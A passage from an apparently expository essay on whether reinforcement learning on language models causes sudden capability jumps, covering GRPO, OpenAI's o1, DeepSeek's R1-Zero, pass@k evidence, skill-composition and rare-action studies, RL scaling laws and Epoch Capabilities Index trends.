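where ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits how much the model can gain from one batch of answers. If ε were 0.2, a correct answer would earn no further credit once its probability had risen by 20%. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1, which allows an elevenfold rise, because a low limit stopped many tokens from contributing to the update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, like the penalty in InstructGPT. Its weight β was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could eventually move a long way.

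PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This prediction is difficult when the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. On the MATH benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's usual setting but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less memory and computation.

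### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the design only in outline. OpenAI used large-scale RL to train the model to write a chain of thought, a long passage of reasoning, before its answer. During training, the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one failed.

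| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong school students | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, Elo rating | 808 | 1258 | 1673 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, general exam questions | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The comparison with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, does not isolate the effect of RL, because OpenAI did not identify o1's base model and gave o1 the maximum thinking time. AIME's all-or-nothing marking can also exaggerate a gain. The Codeforces rating, which rose by 865 points, is less prone to this exaggeration.

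The gains were concentrated in subjects with checkable answers. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, found only modest scores on them at the time.

OpenAI then added search, which raised o1's score on AIME from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the resulting model scored 213 points by selecting which programs to submit, compared with an average of 156 when the programs were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold-medal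 threshold.

In OpenAI's graphs, AIME accuracy rises smoothly with both the computing power used in RL and thinking time. Both graphs plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power used. OpenAI therefore did not see mathematical ability appear suddenly during the training run.

### DeepSeek's R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave a much fuller account in January 2025, when it released R1-Zero and R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a version of it in *Nature* that September, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero is close to a pure test of outcome-reward RL because the researchers started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They asked the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. They rewarded it for correct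 results and for following the format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% by majority vote. In the same run, accuracy on the easier MATH problems soon reached 90 to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

The training curve contains one jump, at step 8,200. The researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at that step, and both accuracy and answer length then rose sharply, so the jump was not a spontaneous change in the model.

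Guo and colleagues describe another sudden change, which they call an "aha moment", in which the model began to write "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. A broader count of ten words that suggest checking or doubt rose gradually, to between five and seven times its starting level. The spikes in "wait" happened close to the change in maximum length, so it is hard to tell whether the habit would have spread so quickly without that change.

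The improvement was mostly gradual from step to step, but the whole run took only about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 processors. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, excluding pretraining and assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The researchers could watch accuracy rise during the run, but the public saw only the finished model.

R1-Zero had drawbacks as a product because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. The researchers made R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning and RL, and they published scores for the intermediate versions.

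| Model | Training after the base model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary fine-tuning and RL | 39.2 | 1134 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| R1-Zero | Outcome-reward RL only | 77.9 | 1444 | 43.2 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of edited R1-Zero solutions | 59.0 | 1534 | 39.6 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1, then outcome-reward RL | 74.0 | 1687 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
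| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 45.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3, then RL with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model of December 2024, is a fairer starting point than the base model. It scored 39.2 on AIME, and R1-Zero scored about twice that. Some AIME problems may have been in the pretraining data, but the result was similar on a Chinese olympiad held after the data's cutoff date, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2 and R1-Zero 88.1.

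R1-Zero showed little improvement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. DeepSeek explained that it had done little RL on such tasks because software tests take a long time to run. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, R1-Zero was far worse than DeepSeek-V3. Outcome-reward RL sharply raised performance on tasks similar to those it rewarded, but it did not produce a jump in general usefulness.

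The Dev1 and Dev3 results suggest that a model can also gain this ability through supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on thousands of solutions raised the base model's AIME score to 59.0, a gain about 70% as large as R1-Zero's. With 800,000 examples, about three-quarters of them reasoning problems, the model matched R1-Zero. However, those solutions came largely from models trained with RL, so in this case RL was needed to find good solutions, which a model could then learn by imitation.

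### Weaker versions before o1

People were already using several weaker versions of the combination before reasoning models appeared, contrary to one premise of the argument for a jump. The simplest was chain-of-thought prompting, which involves no training. Guo and colleagues recount that a few worked examples, or just the instruction to think step by step, make a language model write out intermediate steps and do much better on complex problems. ARC Prize described o1 as the full realisation of this approach, because it applies step-by-step reasoning in training as well as in use.

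In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained networks called verifiers to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, then used them to choose among many attempts. The same kind of search later raised o1's AIME score to 93%. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method in which a model writes solutions, trains on those that reach the right answer, and repeats the process.

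STaR is mathematically close to outcome-reward RL. The basic RL update for a group of answers is

Σ rᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ),

and if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the wrong answers drop out. What remains is the ordinary supervised update on the correct answers. GRPO differs by subtracting the mean, so that it also learns from failures, and by giving more weight to successes on problems where they are rare. It also draws fresh answers from the model throughout training. These are improvements to an existing combination of RL and language modelling, and they do not require a new one.

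Mathematicians recognised the approach as soon as o1 came out. In van Doorn's thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), on a forum for users of the proof-checking program Lean, Jason Rute wrote that it closely resembled what already worked in formal theorem proving, which was search combined with self-improvement through RL. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an introduction to an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes merging language models with AlphaGo-style RL as a long-sought goal of many leading laboratories.

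The premise was therefore false for reasoning models, as it had been for Go, yet mathematics scores still rose steeply within a few months. DeepSeek's explanation is that a strong base model already has the potential for complex reasoning, and that bringing it out takes hard problems, a reliable checker and enough computing power. Whether RL also adds abilities the base model lacks is disputed. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and probably on some answers written by OpenAI's models, which were common on the web pages in its training data. Earlier methods may have gained less because the base models were weaker or the training shorter. DeepSeek first tried its method on a weaker model with about 30 billion parameters, and applied it to its largest model only after seeing promising results. As with AlphaGo, developers saw more of the intermediate steps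 than the public did.

### How performance grows with computing power

For pretraining, researchers have long had scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing power. Comparable work on RL for language models began to appear only in 2025. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on the question, most of it on mathematics problems. They found that accuracy on problems held out from training follows an S-shaped curve,

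R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

Here C is the computing power spent on RL, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In the paper's best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, the model has made about 10% of its eventual gain at a third of C_mid and about 90% at three times C_mid, so about 80% of the gain comes during a ninefold increase in computing power.

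Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extending the curve to 100,000. The actual results followed the curve closely. The method also worked for a larger model and for training on mathematics and programming together. Three repetitions of one run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. A developer with a stable recipe can therefore forecast the later part of a run from the earlier part.

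The forecasts come from fits that leave out roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours, where results were less regular, so they provide little information about how improvement begins. Some recipes became unstable in longer runs. Methods that looked better in small experiments sometimes did worse at larger scale, so researchers who run only small tests may reject a method that would outperform the others in larger ones. This gives some support to the idea that a valuable combination can go unnoticed.

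The ceiling also depends on details unrelated to combining subfields. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The change removed small mismatches between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them. In the complete recipe, the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Longer answers also raised the ceiling, though they slowed progress at first. A larger model had a higher ceiling too, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computing power the smaller one used. A developer with a better base model therefore gets more from the same RL.

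Other studies also find regular growth, though they fit different formulas. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. It fitted a power law, in which performance changes by a constant factor each time resources double. Khatri and colleagues had found power laws less reliable for accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL more broadly, finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in computing power. It also notes that there is still little work on RL scaling.

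A smooth curve like this can still produce a large step between two products. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased RL computing power more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. If B is about 2, a tenfold increase is enough to cover most of the curve. The developer could have predicted the result partway through training, while users would have found the next model much better. It is less clear how well such predictions hold for long tasks that use tools, because Khatri and colleagues left those to future work.

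## When reinforcement learning adds an ability, and why it can do so suddenly

Researchers disagree about how outcome-reward RL raises mathematics scores as steeply as it raised R1-Zero's. Some think the base model could already solve the problems occasionally, and RL only made it do so reliably. Others think RL can create abilities or combine existing ones into something new. If RL only adds reliability, a developer can estimate how much it will improve a model by sampling the base model many times beforehand, but this method may miss a coming jump if RL can do more.

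### Evidence that RL only makes abilities reliable

Most of the evidence comes from pass@k. When a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Because extra attempts help this much, pass@k scores for small and large numbers of attempts (k) can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If RL raises the success rate to 95% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 47.5% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

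*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models from two families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at k = 128. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

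Two other checks supported the same conclusion. The base model could also solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the RL-trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to a text. Under the base model, the RL model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base model's own most likely answers. They measured this for only two problems, so the result is more an illustration than a proof.

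By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by supervised learning on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did clearly better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can teach a model new ways of reasoning, whereas current RL methods cannot. They tried six RL algorithms and found little difference among them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When sampled, the base model solved 23.5% of them on the first attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the gain from a short RL run to better formatting of answers, and finds a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

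### What pass@k can and cannot show

A correct final answer does not prove that the model reasoned correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 23% of them within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that models rarely solved. Among the grade-school problems, the base model got 25 right at least once, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. The same was true for five out of six AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear case. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

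At the other end, RL may still be able to teach a model to solve a problem on which it scores zero. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. RL makes many more attempts than that (over five million in R1-Zero's training run), and a rare success on one problem could help the model with similar ones. Pass@256 is therefore too coarse to distinguish an ability that RL could still pick up from one that is absent.

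Pass@k counts a problem as solved when any of the k answers is correct, even if the user can't tell which one. Someone with a proof checker can find the one correct answer out of 256, but someone asking for medical advice has no such tool. For that person, a model that goes from being right 1% of the time to 80% has gained an ability. On long tasks, where one mistake spoils the result, users mostly need reliability. So even if Yue and colleagues are right that the base model can already produce the solutions, RL could still cause a jump in what people can do with a model.

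Finally, pass@k measures only which problems a model solves, not how it solves them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined both in Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The paper represented each solution as a tree, in which each branch is a smaller calculation that the model could reuse. What the model learned through RL generalized to longer lists of numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. The model mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult throughout.

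### Evidence that RL can combine skills

The opposing evidence comes largely from tasks that base models do badly. Zhang and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 experiment in which prolonged RL improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base models had been weak. They also cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which RL-trained models could handle new combinations of functions that the base model could not.

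Joining two skills inside one model is a small version of joining two subfields, and other researchers have tested when RL can do it. *Select and Improve* (2026) started with models that had learned the separate steps of a kind of algebra problem, then used RL to train them on chains of three to five problems, where each problem needed the answer to the one before. RL extended the skill to these longer chains if the earlier supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if it had included no chains, even though the models had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

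*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast with chains of four operations, such as rotating or shifting, on strings of letters. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined operations brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%. The figures were 48% and 61% on a narrower set of operations. RL alone had up to twice as much training data, so a lack of data doesn't explain its failure.

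Once a model can combine skills a little, RL can greatly improve that ability. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the first, then tests them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems, and one with 30 billion reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on separate skills with training on combined tasks, using computer-science exercises, and finds that models needed the combined tasks to learn how the skills interact.

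In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) deliberately supplied the missing start. They sampled a model 256 times on each problem, then chose ten problems it could barely solve and ten slightly too hard for it. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems and then applied RL to a wider set. After three such rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method used a teacher's solutions, this is weak evidence for RL alone, but it suggests that RL may need little outside help.

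### Two controlled studies

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial base model was trained on, so it is hard to say whether a skill that appears after RL is new. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by creating all the training data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic story problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with RL on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

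On problems like those in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Given 128 attempts at harder problems, the base model solved some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. But RL on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both groups, by up to 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

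A second experiment varied how much of the base model's pretraining data used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The pretraining problems in that setting were all of the simplest kind, with two operations. When they made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL could not extend the model's skills to that setting. When they made up only 1%, RL could do so even for problems with 20 operations.

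These results largely reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which is common in pretraining data. The experiments that found new abilities used tasks that were rare in pretraining but made up of components the models had already seen. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from models hundreds of times smaller than those in the original dispute and trained only on arithmetic stories.

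Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where an engine can judge every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before choosing, and applied RL to chess puzzles. The model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted one law for both stages:

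R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computing power used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term sets the level, which is higher for models that predict human games better. The second adds g points for every tenfold increase in RL computing power, and g is larger for models with more pretraining. Here, pretraining and RL therefore each increase the benefit of doing more of the other. For one small model, the best share of computing power to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew.

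The law holds only on the early part of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found, before performance levels off. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The law has no threshold, which suggests that performance averaged over hundreds of puzzles improves smoothly.

The changes on individual puzzles were less uniform. On easy ones, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often promoted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. For the larger models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled at pass@16, which stayed nearly flat. So pass@k can stay flat even when RL helps a model find some new solutions and makes it lose others.

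### A puzzle world with a rare correct action

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tests how rare an action can be before RL fails to learn it. The test uses a text game in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit from a room. Two tools lie beside it, say a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a few games the rule has changed, and only the hammer works. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell at first whether the key has jammed or the rule has changed. The test has nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool, and another 30 in the background.

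If a rule changes in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ).

For ν = 5%, π is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.44. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

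The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player, who switched with exactly the probability π(k). The resulting base models hedged in the same way, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. RL made them more decisive, lowering the first probability to 10% and raising the second to 77%. It did not simply strengthen the familiar action of using the key, even though the key usually wins.

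Then the researchers made switching rare. In most of the training games, a different scripted player switched only after the key had failed four times, which is too late to help. Depending on the mixture, the training data included use of the hammer after two failures in as many as 1 in 23 decisions or as few as 1 in 23,000. The researchers ran RL 210 times, with seven levels of rarity, three group sizes and ten base models, and gave each run 102,400 attempts.

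| Rules learned | Runs |
|---|---|
| None of the nine | 138 |
| Some | 19 |
| All nine | 53 |

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching had risen by more than 5 percentage points. That is a low bar, but the near absence of partial results is still striking. They say a run "takes off" when it learns more than half of the rules. When switching was most frequent, 21 of 30 runs took off. When it was 1 in 232 or rarer, none of the 90 runs did, and RL lowered the hammer's probability, already small in the base model, by between a quarter and a half.

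The model apparently learned either all nine rules or none because they required the same habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching to it for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers did not examine the networks' internals to confirm this explanation.

### Counting successful groups

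Whether a run took off looked like luck, but its odds were predictable. Since a group of failures teaches the model nothing, a group can teach the new action only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. Let q be the chance that a single attempt does so, and N the number of attempts per group. The expected number of successful groups is then

D = Σ (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ),

where the sum runs over all the groups in the run and q varies from problem to problem. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated D from the base model before RL began. Across 400 runs, the share that took off followed

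P = 1 − exp( −exp( −5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D ) ).

About 10 expected successful groups gave a 10% chance of taking off, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave 90%.

An example with invented numbers for q and the share of relevant problems shows why group size matters. A developer can run 102,400 attempts. The new action is needed on 5% of problems, and on those the base model uses it and wins 2% of the time. The last column applies the formula from the puzzle world.

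| Attempts per group | Groups that need the action | Chance that such a group has a success | Expected successful groups | Chance of taking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 7.8% | 99 | 96% |
| 16 | 320 | 28% | 88 | 93% |
| 64 | 80 | 73% | 58 | 76% |
| 256 | 20 | 99% | 20 | 25% |

The model should win with the new action about 102 times in every row. With groups of 4, those wins are spread over 99 groups. With groups of 256, only 20 groups are for problems that need the action, and each contains about five wins. One win is enough to point a group's update toward the new action, and further wins in the same group add little. The same budget therefore puts groups of 4 well above the even-odds point of 35 groups and groups of 256 below it. Larger groups do worse here only because the budget is fixed, so the model attempts fewer problems.

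The real runs followed this pattern. When the training data showed the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, compared with 3 of 10 with groups of 64 and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Going through the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the result for groups of 256 to 10 of 10. At the 1-in-232 level, no run had taken off on the original budget. With four or eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the 15.1 the formula had predicted, so the earlier runs had failed because their budget was too small.

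The base model's ability matters just as much. If the chance of success in the illustrative example fell from 2% to 0.2%, groups of 4 would yield only 10 successful groups, and the chance of taking off would drop from 96% to 10%. For rare actions, D is roughly the number of relevant attempts multiplied by q, so better pretraining and a larger RL budget can substitute for each other, and their effects multiply when both improve. Two developers with similar RL methods could get opposite results because one had a slightly better base model.

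Restarting from the base model after a failure wastes whatever progress the run has made. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 attempts succeeded when the researchers ran RL straight through, but only 3 of 10 did when they split the budget among eight fresh starts. Continuing a failed run worked in 21 of 30 cases.

### Why the change can be abrupt

Learning speeds up as successes become more common. In runs that repeated each problem eight times, the chance of winning with the hammer on those problems grew sixfold in 100 steps, which gave later groups many more successes to learn from. In runs without repeats, the chance of winning with the hammer on new problems fell to 0.7 of its starting value. The model was winning most games with the key, and RL was reinforcing that.

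The earlier example of a model that chooses between a right method and a wrong one can show what this does to the timing. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean, as in the puzzle experiments, the chance p of the right choice changes at an average rate proportional to

p² (1 − p)².

The square is there because rare successes give only a weak push to the model's parameters, and because the same push moves a probability near zero much less than one near 50%. For a model that starts with a 1% success rate, getting from 1% to 2% takes 42% of the total time needed to reach 90%, while getting from 10% to 90% takes 22%. A model that starts at 0.1% needs more than eight times as long to reach 90%. If both train for the same period, the first may reach 90% while the second has barely improved, even though they started less than one percentage point apart.

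The puzzle experiments are more direct evidence for a threshold than for a sudden change during training, because the table of rules learned compares runs at their end. Shen and colleagues mention some evidence of sudden change from Sun and colleagues, who found that RL on some families of problems produced a sudden transition after a long plateau, of the kind researchers call "grokking", but produced nothing on others.

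The exact numbers should not be applied to large language models, because the networks in the puzzle world had only 1.3 to 85 million parameters, a vocabulary of 108 tokens and one kind of decision to learn. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested variations on the group method but no other type of RL. They changed the training recipe in twelve ways. Across 910 runs, including those with the original recipe, the number of successful groups always predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. But the number of groups needed varied with the recipe. A lower learning rate, for example, doubled or tripled it. Their combined formula also failed to predict results for model sizes and lower learning rates left out of the fit.

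They tried the game on Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. On single decisions, it behaved roughly as expected and was less likely to switch when the usual tool was more familiar. But it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it wrote invalid moves, so they could not run RL on it. No one has tested the count at the scale of the leading models.

### One skill and overall capability

Even if large models learn skills in this all-or-nothing way, their overall capability doesn't have to jump, because one skill barely changes an average over many. The base model gets some skills right more often than others, so skills pass their thresholds at different times and budgets. Many such steps added together can look like the smooth curves of Khatri and colleagues or the chess law of Shen and colleagues.

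*Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) shows how little one skill may change overall accuracy. Wang and Chen looked for phrases that marked failing attempts late in RL, gave the base model 35 million more tokens of ordinary text containing those phrases, and ran RL again. In one model with 4 billion parameters, none of the 56 attempts containing "the inverse of A" were correct before the extra training. Afterward, 2,219 attempts contained the phrase, and about half were correct. Part of that change may come from the model using the phrase on easier problems. Wang and Chen highlight gains in overall accuracy from several models and tests, but these are only about two points, and repeated runs differed by about one.

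Before RL strengthens a skill in this way, the model already has a weak version of it. In the illustrative example, the base model solves the relevant problems 2% of the time, so anyone who can check the results could find a success by searching through many attempts. The ability can therefore show up in the capability trend before RL lets the model succeed in fewer attempts. Developers also keep increasing their RL budgets and can continue a stalled run, so an ability that one run misses may appear in the next.

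The exception would be a skill whose absence holds back many tasks at once. The puzzle world was an extreme case, because one habit governed all nine rules. When switching was most frequent, RL with small groups closed 83% of the gap between the base model and the best possible play. A similar habit in a large model, such as noticing that a plan has failed and trying another, could improve performance on thousands of long tasks at once. The five-ability example suggests that the gain would be large if the model's other abilities were already strong. None of these studies identifies such a skill in a leading model.

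Predicting a sudden jump would also be harder than in the game. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote the game's rules, so they knew which action to look for and could calculate its probability, even when it was as low as 1 in 100,000. A developer who doesn't know which skill is missing can't measure how often it appears, and 256 samples per problem would probably not reveal it.

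## What measured trends show: a jump or a change of slope

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, long enough ago to see how adding RL to language models affected broad measures of AI capability. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses an index because models tend to reach the top of any single benchmark within one to three years, which is too short a period to track a long trend.

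Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three numbers from benchmark scores alone, without release dates or computing power, so no trend over time is built in. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150.

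According to Epoch AI, the index's scale is arbitrary but linear, so a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But *General capability*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, and argues that the benchmarks depend heavily on the models. Expressing gains as years of earlier progress removes the arbitrary scale, because doubling every score would also double the earlier rate. It doesn't correct for an uneven scale, where a point near 140 stands for more or less ability than a point near 127.

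### The size of the step to o1

Epoch AI published these scores in a table based on data from 1 September 2026.

| Best model at the time | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed by definition |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |

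The best score rose by 12.7 points between June and December 2024. In the 15 months before that, it had risen by only 3.8 points, or 3.0 a year. At that rate, a gain of 12.7 points would have taken 4.2 years. It took half a year, so the jump is equivalent to 3.7 years of progress. This figure and the other jump sizes below come from applying AI Impacts' formula to Epoch's table, and are not Epoch's own.

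Whether the data show a jump or a change of slope depends heavily on which earlier trend is the baseline. GPT-4 was a large advance that other models barely improved on for a year, so a trend that starts with it is unusually flat. In a longer series that begins in December 2021, Epoch found a rate of 8.3 points a year up to the spring of 2024. Epoch also drew a straight line through the ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On its release date, o1 was 8.4 points above that line.

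| Earlier trend | Points a year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 3.7 years |
| Best models from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.0 year |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 1.3 years |

The largest of these estimates, 3.7 years, is also the least reliable. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, the earlier rate was 7.3 points a year and the jump was only about 1.3 years. If it was at the top, there was no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the formula gives no finite answer. The estimate also combines two releases, with o1-mini about two years ahead of the trend and o1 adding slightly less.

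Still, o1 scored well above the 90% prediction interval of 129.0 to 139.2 that Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models gives for mid-December 2024. In September, o1-mini had scored just inside the interval, so it alone would not have been strong evidence of a break.

None of the estimates reaches AI Impacts' ten-year mark. At 8.3 points a year, that would take a jump of more than 83 points, about twice the total gain from GPT-4 to the leading model of September 2026. A jump of one to four years is closer to the known cases in AI. At four years, o1's jump would equal the one in computer chess in 2008 and still be smaller than most estimates for AlphaGo.

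### The steeper trend that followed

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet at 8 April 2024. The slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. A single straight line fitted less well, but Epoch did not test a smooth exponential curve, and it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

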